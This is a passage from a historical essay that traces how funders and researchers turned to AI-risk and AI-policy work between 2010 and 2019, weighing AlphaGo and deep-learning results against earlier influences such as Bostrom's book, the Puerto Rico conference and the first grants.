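DeepMind got some of its first money from the circle around the AI-risk groups. In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by MIRI's predecessor and funded by the investor Peter Thiel. Hodson reported that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, mainly for the chance to speak with Thiel for a minute. DeepMind later raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Unlike most people worried about AI, Thiel had said in 2009 that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive. Even so, people in this circle were funding AGI research two years before AlexNet, so the milestones came partly from the community that later reacted to them.

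The order of events is less clear for Jaan Tallinn. His investment in DeepMind "first ignited his concerns" about superhuman AI, according to Fortune (2020), but Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* emphasises his connection with Yudkowsky and MIRI, through which he met many people in the industry. Correcting the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn wrote that his fund had joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1%. He helped found CSER in 2012, a year before the Atari preprint and so close to AlexNet's win that autumn that the win is unlikely to have been a cause. If DeepMind did alarm him, he was probably reacting to what its founders planned to build, since they had not yet published any famous results.

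Elon Musk met Hassabis at a conference in 2012, according to Isaacson (2023) in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*. Hassabis raised the possibility that machines might become superintelligent and dispose of humanity. According to the magazine version, Time's *The Control Key* (2023), Musk thought silently for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor it. In this account the conversation changed Musk's mind, but the account is a later retelling and doesn't rule out that he had also heard about ImageNet.

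Musk soon began to worry about who would control AI. He repeatedly raised its dangers with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who dismissed them. After a quarrel that Isaacson dates to 2013, Musk urged Hassabis not to sell DeepMind to Google because "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", according to a passage from Isaacson's biography quoted in Fortune. On LessWrong, a forum where many people in the AI-risk groups wrote, readers discussing Musk's stake in DeepMind focused on safety instead. In the thread *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, one commenter complained that DeepMind was doing standard AI research and no safety engineering. Another hoped the debate would now move on to what kind of organisation could best prevent unsafe AI.

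Tallinn later helped found FLI, and Musk paid for its 2015 grant programme. Both men are documented to have invested in DeepMind before they supported this work. One could infer that the Atari results persuaded either of them to give, but the inference is weak because both were involved before the preprint.

In spring 2014, a few months before *Superintelligence* came out, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article urging people to take superintelligent machines seriously. The article cited self-driving cars, the victory of IBM's Watson on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the voice assistants on phones as signs of rapid progress. It was written for the general public, so Russell may have had more technical results in mind. But the article is evidence of a general sense that AI progress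 was accelerating, and only indirectly of the influence of ImageNet or Atari.

### OpenAI as a rival to Google

The clearest reaction to Google's purchases was the founding of another laboratory, OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The emails became public in a later lawsuit and are collected in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v Altman*.

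Altman also promised that the project would comply with regulation and "aggressively support" it. In June he advised Musk to hold back a "regulation letter" until the laboratory was running, then publish it with some thoughts on the constraints the world needed. He offered to leave Musk's name off. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The letter is the most direct link in these years between fear of concentrated AI research and government policy. Altman's plans for overseeing the laboratory were more detailed. He proposed a board of five, including Bill Gates and Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, to decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of anything that could endanger humanity.

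OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December with $1 billion in pledges. Musk had asked for a figure that large because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. The founders wrote that solving chess had taught researchers less about general intelligence than they had hoped, but that deep learning was now succeeding in many different areas, including object recognition, machine translation and speech recognition. They proposed nothing for governments to do. AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui was still secret, so its announcement cannot have led to OpenAI's founding. Deep learning's progress and Google's lead can each explain the timing.

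The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reprinted the announcement the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), but where OpenAI's page has AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", FLI's version has "as is possible safely". People soon disputed whether distributing AI so widely was safe at all. In *Should AI Be Open*, which FLI republished, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined well-meaning elites who break a monopoly on nuclear weapons by sending every household instructions for building one. When a correspondent sent Musk this essay in January 2016, Sutskever, by then OpenAI's research director, accepted part of its argument. He agreed that if AI suddenly became much more capable and unsafe AI was easier to build than safe AI, openness would help any unscrupulous person with enough computers. He therefore expected OpenAI to share less of its science as it got closer to building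 AI.

Musk gave a more personal version in court in April 2026, while suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI, and he had wanted "the opposite of Google". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also recalled Google having all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015. Musk had an obvious interest in how the jury saw the founding, so the emails are better evidence. They confirm that Google was the worry, though Altman made the proposal in them.

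Musk may have had AlphaGo in mind when he wrote in an email on 22 February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and was "obviously making major progress". He sent it about four weeks after *Nature* published the Fan Hui result and before the match in Seoul, but he didn't mention Go, so the connection is an inference. He proposed paying researchers more. Greg Brockman, another founder, had just told him that Facebook had verbally offered one member of the founding team about $1.25 million a year.

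OpenAI's founders hoped that many AI systems with similar abilities could keep any one bad actor in check. The 2013 race model suggests instead that a new competitor that badly wants the leader to lose increases the danger, because it adds both another team and more enmity between teams.

### Open Philanthropy's 10% estimate

Open Philanthropy gave the fullest account of how recent results affected its priorities. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) set out the forecast behind the organization's plan to make risks from advanced AI a major priority that year. He published it on 6 May, less than two months after Lee Sedol's defeat.

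The forecast concerned transformative AI, his term for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky listed three kinds of system that would probably qualify:

- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a change
- AI that could do most of the full-time jobs of 2016, or jobs earning over half of the world's wages, at roughly what people cost
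- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI technology that drives such a change directly

He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

Surveys supported Karnofsky's view but were not his main reason for it. He considered one by Vincent Müller and Bostrom the most useful. It asked leading AI researchers for the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines able to do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034. Karnofsky suspected that the researchers had answered without much thought, and that people willing to answer such questions might be unusually enthusiastic. They might also have overlooked how fast money and researchers were entering the field, which would make their dates too late. He also found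 little guidance in comparisons between computers and the processing power of the brain.

Karnofsky relied more on long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They mainly discussed whether AI needs a separate insight for each human ability or whether a few general methods will cover most of them. Progress will come piece by piece if every ability needs its own algorithm, but if a few methods are enough, one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might produce transformative AI. Karnofsky thought neuroscience and the history of AI were compatible with either answer, but recent progress was some evidence for general methods.

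The advisers and three other young researchers then listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but researchers had not yet reproduced. The list was not obviously long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. The group's combined views implied a chance of at least 10%.

Daniel Dewey compiled the recent results for the post. The advisers chose those that had most impressed or surprised academic researchers, so they left out self-driving cars and Watson's *Jeopardy!* win, two of the examples in Russell's 2014 article.

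| Area | Results in the 2016 post |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | Best error rate in the ImageNet contest down from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person |
| Speech recognition | Errors on a standard test down from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015 |
| Go | AlphaGo's wins in 8 of 10 games in October 2015, counting informal ones, and 4 of 5 against Lee Sedol |
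| Wider uses of deep learning | The Atari player, image description, translation and image generation |

Karnofsky's list includes AlphaGo, with a caveat he gave no other result. He called it debatable whether the program's performance was surprising or a major leap, given how much investment and hardware had gone into it. His only other mention of AlphaGo was as an example of play that commentators had found creative. He also named the findings that could have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of open problems, or lower odds from his advisers. He did not include a different score in Seoul among them, and his argument would hold without AlphaGo, although it does depend on deep learning.

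The timing also counts against AlphaGo as the trigger for this decision. Karnofsky had been investigating the question for about a year, so he began well before anyone outside a small group knew about the Fan Hui match. The Seoul match could still have raised the odds his advisers gave, but he gave no sign that it did.

Karnofsky's post is the best evidence for the early-results explanation, but he admitted it has weaknesses. The advisers were his friends, were early in their careers, and did not represent the field. He had run his conclusions past other researchers in confidence and found few signs that they were unreasonable, but he could not publish those conversations and did not expect outsiders to find the post very convincing. His estimate is therefore hard to check, but this does little to weaken it as evidence of what moved a funder, since Open Philanthropy was about to act on it.

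Karnofsky wrote that if he had not believed in the 10% figure, advanced AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but not such a high priority. Older arguments were therefore enough to justify paying some attention to AI, and recent progress in deep learning increased the amount.

He deliberately left out the risks and what to do about them. His definition allowed for surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are plainly matters for governments, but he drew no policy conclusion from that. A 10% chance within 20 years is a reason to act quickly on whatever one thinks will help, and a donor who accepted that estimate could reasonably have spent the whole budget on technical safety.

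## First-hand accounts from the people who moved into policy work

Karnofsky's forecast gave no particular reason to choose policy, but several people who took up policy work or decided to fund it have explained what changed their minds. Others in the same circle wrote about AlphaGo during the weeks it was winning.

### First reactions to AlphaGo

FLI published comments from AI researchers three times in under eight weeks. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016), which appeared on 28 January, Francesca Rossi of IBM admitted that researchers had not expected computers to master Go so soon. Stuart Russell was more careful, saying he couldn't tell whether the result was as important as Deep Blue's win over Kasparov because Fan Hui was considerably weaker than the best players. But Fan had lost all five formal games, and Russell would not predict that humans would stay ahead much longer.

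After the first game in Seoul, the computer scientist Bart Selman told Conn that AI progress was "clearly accelerating" (*The Human Dethroning Continues*, 2016). Russell was impressed that AlphaGo could beat every earlier program even with its search switched off.

The third article, *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016), came out a week after the match and focused more on its consequences. Russell pointed out that little in AlphaGo was new. The idea of searching a tree of moves dates from 1913, neural networks from the 1940s and reinforcement learning from the 1950s. Most researchers had assumed that a Go program would have to break the board into parts, as people do, and then work out how the parts fit together. Russell had hoped for such a program because an AI acting in the real world would probably need the same skill. DeepMind had managed without it, and Russell concluded that the existing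 techniques might be more powerful than researchers had thought. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, suggested that if known components were enough for Go, fewer breakthroughs might remain before general AI than people had believed.

The social scientists Conn interviewed came closest to discussing policy. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT, expected AI to eliminate some jobs and create others, and thought society's choices would determine whether the people who lost jobs could do the new ones. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist at Columbia University, complained that fear of future AI distracted people from present problems such as bias and privacy. Neither they nor the AI researchers proposed a law or a programme of research on governance. This is evidence against the trigger explanation, since FLI existed to reduce this kind of risk and had just seen the most famous AI result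 in years. The evidence is only mild, though, because Conn mostly asked AI researchers about AI progress.

Miles Brundage was already in the field when AlphaGo became public, having called for research on AI governance a year earlier. Between the Fan Hui announcement and the Seoul match, he wrote a long essay arguing that people should be slightly less impressed by AlphaGo. The program differed from older Go programs in budget as well as algorithms. Its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program was known to have used. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while a rival program might have one or two. Adding hardware, without changing the method, raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000 Elo, roughly the difference between amateur and professional play.

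Brundage also doubted that the win had come a decade early. Go programs from Facebook and the makers of Zen had improved quickly in the preceding months by adding neural networks. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was off by about a year. His forecast weakens Bostrom's book as evidence that the win was a surprise, because Bostrom had also extrapolated from the progress of Go programs but predicted a much later date. Someone following the field carefully could have expected AlphaGo at about the time it arrived, though evidently few people did.

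Brundage wanted researchers to account for hardware, data and effort when forecasting AI progress. He took one worrying lesson from AlphaGo, which was that human ability may cover only a narrow range of possible skill. With enough computing power, a future program might go from amateur to superhuman in one step. He did not present any of this as a reason for people working on AI policy to change what they study.

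Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI was much more alarmed. On 27 January he wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was a sign that little time remained, unlike Deep Blue or self-driving cars. He had told people privately that he would take it as a warning if a neural network suddenly played Go far better than the trend implied. Human masters play largely by intuition, so if a fairly general learning method could match them, human intelligence might be less complicated than it looked. He thought the next sign might be a similar jump in machines' ability to write programs.

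In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, written during the match, Yudkowsky (2016) drew a lesson about safety from AlphaGo's play. The program chooses moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would choose a move that wins by half a point 99 times in 100 over one that wins by twenty points 95 times in 100. Human experts judge a position partly by visible territory, so they thought games were even when Lee was probably already losing. Yudkowsky concluded that people in conflict with something smarter than themselves may not notice that anything is wrong until the end.

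Yudkowsky also thought AlphaGo supported his side of an old argument with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had expected AI to advance through many companies trading components, while Yudkowsky expected one project with an important insight to jump ahead of everyone else. DeepMind had done that in Go and, as far as he knew, had no help from the companies that sold Go programs. He noted that only five months had passed between the Fan Hui games and the Seoul match.

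After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note conceding that the result invalidated at least part of his post. He wrote that AlphaGo might be "superhuman with bugs", and that machines might remain mostly better than people but still beatable for longer than he had thought.

A company far ahead of its rivals is an obvious subject for policy, and the 2013 race model was about that kind of lead. But Yudkowsky made no proposal for governments, and MIRI's programme remained technical. So the strongest alarm about AlphaGo came from a group that did not turn to policy, while a researcher who already worked on policy thought people were making too much of the result. If alarm about AlphaGo had driven the policy turn, the most alarmed people would probably have been the ones who moved into policy.

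### Yudkowsky on fire alarms

A year and a half later, Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event could settle the matter for everybody. MIRI announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter*. The essay begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. A student alone responded 75% of the time. When three students sat together, five groups out of eight did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

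Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Each person tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, sees calm faces, and concludes that nothing is wrong. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But people leave when they hear an alarm, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and nobody will look foolish for walking out.

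Yudkowsky thought AI would produce many warning signs but never a clear alarm. Even the people closest to a technology often can't tell how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and within three years he was running one. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, who had just agreed that general AI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure nobody could do within two years. After a silence, only two of them answered.

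AlphaGo was Yudkowsky's main example of an ambiguous warning sign. Some people had predicted that machines would master Go only near the end of the path to general AI, and Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's methods were more general than Deep Blue's. But anyone could reply that Go had turned out to be easier than it looked, as people had said about chess. Nobody has watched a thousand civilisations develop AI, so nobody knows how long general AI usually takes to arrive after a Go victory.

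In early 2016, Yudkowsky, Russell and Brundage, all in or near the AI-risk groups, disagreed about how much AlphaGo meant. Since even people who already took AI risk seriously couldn't agree on this, what AlphaGo proved is unlikely to have been enough to move a whole field at once.

It could still move individuals who had decided in advance what they would count as a warning. One reader of the essay commented that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to, and that AI researchers might choose a future advance and train themselves to respond to it. Another had kept Go on a private list of late warning signs, and was far more worried after AI mastered the game. A third had been waiting for warning signs and now planned to stop waiting. These are a few comments on a forum frequented by people worried about AI, so they don't show how common this was. But at least one person who had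 chosen a warning sign in advance went on to run a research centre.

### Allan Dafoe's canary

Allan Dafoe gave the clearest testimony that AlphaGo changed somebody's plans, in Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale who studied the causes of war and later became the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI at FHI.

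Dafoe had been interested in AI since he was a student. He followed Kasparov's match against Deep Blue and read Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He was impressed by a graph in the book that extended the growth of computing power far into the future and compared it with the brains of animals, one human and all humans combined. Dafoe thought the comparison with brains had serious problems and that Kurzweil was too optimistic about how society would cope. Still, the graph persuaded him that very powerful computers would exist within a hundred years.

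Dafoe looked for a way to study this and started a doctorate in science and technology studies at Cornell. The department mostly explained technology by its makers' choices, while he was interested in how competition limits those choices. One case in his master's thesis was Japan, whose rulers tried to preserve their society by isolating it, until the American navy forced its way in. He considered studying AI's effect on jobs, then became "distracted", as he put it, by war and peace between great powers. That was the subject of his doctorate and his early career at Yale.

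Dafoe kept talking about AI with friends, and often ended by telling them not to worry, because machines were still worse than people at Go. Go has fixed rules, two players and no hidden information, so he reasoned that a machine that couldn't win at it was nowhere near investing money better than people or running a country. When DeepMind revealed AlphaGo in 2016, he no longer had that reassurance. Go had been his canary in the coal mine, he said, and it had "keeled over and died". For years he had planned to start working on AI once he had tenure, which would give him the freedom to choose risky subjects. Now he decided he couldn't wait that long, so he contacted Nick Bostrom and began to collaborate with FHI.

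AlphaGo was a trigger for Dafoe because it affected when he started working on AI, but he was already interested in the field and intended to work on it. With Go as his test, he had in effect made himself a plan like the pledge Bostrom suggested in 2014, under which researchers would do more about safety if superintelligence began to look closer.

Two other records support Dafoe's account of when he changed subjects, though neither gives his reason. Oxford Martin School's short biography, *Allan Dafoe*, places him at Yale before 2016, working on great-power peace. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* names him as a collaborator on that year's survey of machine-learning researchers.

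### One person's reasons and a field's

Earlier in the same interview, Robert Wiblin had asked why so many people were becoming interested in AI strategy, and had suggested AlphaGo or *Superintelligence* as possible causes. Dafoe said that interest in governing AI follows directly from concern about transformative AI, so it grew for the same reasons as interest in AI safety, but about two years later. He said AI researchers noticed the problem first because they were closer to the technology than social scientists and policymakers were. He also thought that the book had a huge effect on awareness of the dangers of advanced AI, and that AlphaGo had a tremendous effect on awareness of transformative AI itself.

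The two-year figure came from conversations at FLI's conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Several people there said that AI strategy was about where AI safety had been at the Puerto Rico conference in 2015. Dafoe made the same comparison in a talk in Boston in 2017. At the time of the Puerto Rico conference, safety was almost a secret interest. Dafoe repeated a story about a doctoral student and supervisor who met there, neither having known that the other cared about it. By 2017, leading laboratories had safety teams.

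If this is right, AlphaGo can't have been the original cause. Interest in AI safety was already growing in January 2015, before AlphaGo had played a professional. The match may have led social scientists to follow sooner, but Dafoe did not claim that, and the two-year estimate of the gap is too rough to test it because it came from conversations at a conference.

Dafoe's two answers are compatible because one explains why he began in 2016 rather than after tenure, and the other explains why there was a field for him to join. FHI had been publishing on AI races since 2013 and had won money for a joint policy centre in July 2015, so Bostrom already wanted this work done when Dafoe wrote to him. Without such an institute, Dafoe might have written a paper or two about AI and remained a scholar of war. FHI would presumably have found another political scientist if AlphaGo had never happened, or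 found Dafoe himself a few years later.

In a field this small, however, one person's timing can affect everybody else's work. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that his group had almost a dozen people. As its director, he prepared a research agenda that covered the technical landscape, the politics of AI and the institutions that might govern it. He and his colleagues closely studied the failed attempts to put nuclear weapons under international control after 1945, as one would expect of a group led by a specialist in great-power conflict. If AlphaGo brought him in several years early, it probably influenced the field's form as well as its size, though this inference rests on a guess about who else might have led the group.

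Dafoe also kept using Go in his arguments. In Boston, he showed his audience Lee Sedol's confident remarks before the match and Lee's shock afterwards, and treated them as an allegory for humanity. He wanted people to have at least a few years' notice before machines overtook them at strategically important tasks, so he and his colleagues were listing future AI achievements, including some "canaries" that would signal that large changes were close.

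He told Wiblin that AI as it already existed could cause serious harm if companies and governments merely collected more data and built more computers, so his case for policy did not depend on Go or even on superintelligence. Such AI could put many people out of work and concentrate industry in a few firms. A dictator with autonomous weapons would no longer need soldiers willing to shoot at a crowd. Better sensors and image analysis might reveal where nuclear-armed submarines are hiding, which would make each side less sure that it could retaliate after an attack.

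Dafoe had also come to share part of Brundage's view, that AlphaGo surprised people less because of a technical breakthrough than because DeepMind had put more talent and money into Go than outsiders realised. He still counted it as an example of how quickly progress can come, along with the Atari game Frostbite. Programs played Frostbite very badly from 2013 to mid-2015, and extrapolating from that trend would have put human-level play somewhere between 2050 and 2100, but within about a year they were better than people.

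### Karnofsky and the silence of experts

Holden Karnofsky, who was responsible for far more money, took a very different route. He explained it later in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had heard Yudkowsky's arguments in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, and found them fascinating. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible and might not share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI, so he assumed the experts had good objections they weren't bothering to explain.

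By 2012 Karnofsky thought he knew the main objection to MIRI's position, and he published a long criticism of MIRI that year. MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent, which pursues goals by acting in the world. Karnofsky expected that people could build it as a tool, which gives them information and leaves the action to them, much as a map program suggests a route without driving the car.

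In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. He learned that most of his friends' colleagues either weren't interested in the risks MIRI discussed or avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious, and that they didn't necessarily have reasons for dismissing it. In June 2014, after GiveWell's staff had begun to investigate, he wrote that his best guess was that the experts were neglecting a real possibility.

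*Superintelligence* came out soon afterwards, and Karnofsky called its publication and reception his most dramatic update. He had skimmed the book beforehand and thought it made much the same arguments as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully. He would have confidently predicted that AI researchers would ignore or ridicule it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not convince him, and no AI researcher used his own distinction between tools and agents. Many of the book's points were apparently new to people in the field, so they could hardly have rejected them years before.

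The Puerto Rico conference also changed his view substantially. He thought FLI's open letter was worded too broadly to count as an endorsement of Bostrom, but the letter and reports from people who had attended the conference together convinced him that the strong hidden objections did not exist. By early 2015 he believed that the risk was real.

Deep learning was one of several lesser reasons. As Karnofsky learned more about it and about reinforcement learning, he came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools and that people would struggle to see how such systems reached their decisions. His opinion also improved of MIRI's management and of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. He changed his mind about timelines during 2015, which made the cause more attractive. His explanation does not mention AlphaGo. He is unlikely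 to have forgotten it, because he wrote the explanation only months after the Seoul match and had included the match in his list of AI results that May.

Karnofsky made much the same mistake as the students in the smoky room. He saw experts who looked unconcerned and inferred that there was nothing to worry about, but some of them were keeping quiet for fear of seeming foolish. He learned what people in the field really thought from a book and a conference. His experience supports part of Yudkowsky's argument, since he was stuck for social reasons and more evidence about AI progress might not have helped. But it also suggests that Yudkowsky was too pessimistic, because a small group can have something like a fire alarm if its members meet and find out that the others are worried too.

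His testimony is also easier to check than Dafoe's. The criticism of MIRI dates from 2012 and the guess about neglected risks from 2014, so he could not have rearranged those parts of the story afterwards. But it is limited as evidence about the move into policy, because Karnofsky was explaining why he came to believe that advanced AI might end up with the wrong goals. That belief can lead a donor to fund computer scientists as easily as political scientists. He did say that the risks combined technical and social considerations and that no existing academic field covered them, which is a reason to fund policy research, but that statement doesn't describe how he decided to fund it.

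### Brundage, Flynn and the newcomers

In June 2017, after he had joined FHI, Brundage told Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, that he used to work on energy policy in Washington and had moved gradually into AI policy because it was more neglected and could have a very large impact. He described comparing two careers and did not attribute the move to any particular event. His writings from 2014 and 2015 support this account.

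His view of the field's growth was much like Dafoe's. He thought AI policy was where AI safety had been a few years earlier, when Bostrom's book had given people a vocabulary but nobody had a concrete research agenda. He credited the Puerto Rico conference and Elon Musk's donation afterward with bringing a lot of attention to AI safety.

The policy problem he emphasised most was also an old one, that competing companies or countries might neglect safety. He cited the 2013 race model as a stark version of this. He wanted a scheme that developers would have their own reasons to join, perhaps because only those who accepted safety monitoring would get access to the newest breakthroughs or computing power. He also wanted governments to employ people who understood AI, but he was wary of letting governments lead, in case they treated AI as a matter of national security and made a race more likely.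 More than a year after AlphaGo beat Lee, his agenda was recognisably the one from before the match, with more thought about how to carry it out.

Dafoe spoke of a lunch table in London that was by this time full of talented people looking for a way to contribute. His colleague Carrick Flynn, however, wrote in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) that the questions in AI strategy were so tangled and poorly defined that few researchers could make progress on them, and that the institutions could not yet absorb many new people. He thought the field mainly needed "disentanglement research", which means identifying the basic concepts and questions so that others can then work on them. Flynn's post, from September 2017, now carries a label saying that he no longer endorses it.

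His complaint matters for the audience explanation because, even if the match inspired many people to apply, the field could not have grown in proportion while it lacked supervisors and clear projects. A surge of interest in 2016 might therefore have produced research and jobs only years later, when they would be hard to connect to Go. Flynn's post doesn't establish that AlphaGo caused the surge, and the newcomers at Dafoe's table could as easily have come through Bostrom's book or the effective altruism movement.

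### Hindsight and missing witnesses

Dafoe and Karnofsky both described changes of mind after they knew where the changes had led. Yudkowsky was writing about inventions in his fire-alarm essay when he gave a warning that is useful here too. People who look back know which signs turned out to be important and forget how many others looked just as important at the time. Dafoe presumably also heard about AlexNet, *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico letter. Some of these may have been preparing him to change his plans for years, and AlphaGo may only have been the last and most memorable influence.

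A conversion story also works well in an interview because it has a date and a telling detail, and it lets the speaker explain a complicated choice in under a minute. Wiblin mentioned AlphaGo near the start of the conversation, long before he asked Dafoe how he got into the field. Dafoe responded to that first mention by saying AlphaGo was part of his own history, so he probably had the story ready, but it is impossible to know how he would have answered if nobody had brought up Go.

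In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe divided his academic work into chapters on technological determinism, great-power politics and statistical methods, each with some relevance to AI. In this account, his move into AI governance looks like the continuation of a long-standing interest in how far people can control technology. This differs from the canary story, but both can be true. By the time of the interview he was working for Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo and which he had joined after leading the governance centre until 2021. An employee has some reason to speak well of the company's achievements, but the canary story is more credible because he had told it years before he took the job.

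Karnofsky's account may be biased in a different way. A funder wants to be seen as changing his mind for good reasons, and his readers admired people who revise their beliefs when the evidence changes. Being impressed by experts' reactions sounds more respectable than being frightened by a board game. There is no sign that he concealed anything, and he was frank about having been wrong for years. But just as Dafoe would naturally remember the dead canary, someone in Karnofsky's position would remember the arguments better than the excitement.

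The larger problem is that the evidence comes from Dafoe, Karnofsky, Brundage and Yudkowsky, who all became prominent and whose accounts appeared on websites run by AI-risk groups or effective altruists. People who were alarmed by the match but went back to their old jobs, or who tried the field for a year and left, don't get invited onto podcasts about careers in AI policy. If only one in a thousand political scientists who watched AlphaGo win changed subject, his account would be honest but wouldn't show how rarely the match had that effect.

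People who entered the field by other routes might also give different accounts. Jack Clark came to OpenAI from technology journalism, and a reporter who covered AI every week might have noticed deep learning long before the match in Seoul. Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before she helped set up a policy centre in Washington, and someone at a funder might have been following Karnofsky's investigation. Officials in Seoul or Beijing had no particular reason to have read Bostrom, and the match could have been their introduction to the subject.

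The most useful evidence would be what people wrote while deciding whether to move into policy work, such as job applications and letters to possible employers. Dafoe's first message to Bostrom would be a good place to start. If he gave AlphaGo as his reason there, nobody would have to rely on his later memory.

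## Grants, hiring and new organisations from 2015 to 2019

Funders published most of the dates and sums of their grants at the time, so the records don't depend on anyone's memory. They begin well before AlphaGo. By the end of 2015, while AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui was still secret, donors had promised money for two research centres that would study AI policy.

### Musk's programme and the first policy centre

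Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in January 2015, just after the Puerto Rico conference. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he did so because he saw how widely AI researchers agreed with FLI's open letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said. FLI soon invited proposals for $6 million of the money. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes two kinds of grant in the invitation, one for research projects and one for new centres working on policy and forecasting. FLI had therefore planned to pay for policy work about a year before the Go result came out.

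Nearly 300 teams applied, and on 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 winners, who would share almost $7 million. Most of the projects were technical. The largest award, and the only centre grant, went to Nick Bostrom for a joint centre of FHI and CSER. It was worth $1.5 million, about 21% of the total. Policy work received somewhat more than this in total, because FLI also funded smaller studies of legal liability for AI systems, human control of weapons and the effects of AI on the economy.

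Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, reproduced the plan for the centre. Its staff would develop policies for governments, industry leaders and others to adopt, with the long-term effects of AI in mind. According to the plan, governments had often made policy for powerful technologies, such as nuclear fission, only after the technology was in use. Safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put into practice, so people had to develop them before anyone could build it. This was Bostrom's reasoning from 2014, and the plan cited no recent AI result to support it.

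FHI began hiring at once. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), it had vacancies for policy analysts as well as computer scientists, and its growth followed the success of *Superintelligence*. Cecilia Tilli of FHI said that rising interest in the subject was allowing policy analysts to work on it for the first time.

Open Philanthropy, then still part of GiveWell, named AI risk a priority cause in March 2015. It later added $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round because the $6 million available could not cover all the good proposals. GiveWell regretted that some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew during the process, which may be why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Even if progress in deep learning had prompted donors to give, most of the money went to other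 kinds of research.

GiveWell also disclosed ties between the people involved. Daniel Dewey of FHI, who helped run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead. Beckstead had worked at FHI and took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Five applicants also had ties to FHI. An independent panel reviewed the proposals, so this need not have been favouritism, but Musk's money, Open Philanthropy's money and the new centre cannot count as three separate judgments that policy mattered.

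The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, was more of an outsider. On 4 December 2015 Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) announced the trust's support for a Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The grant was about ten times as large as FLI's, but the centre covered a much broader subject, the opportunities and challenges AI creates for humanity. FHI was one of the partners, so even this money went partly to people who had been making the case for years.

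### Open Philanthropy's decision of May 2016

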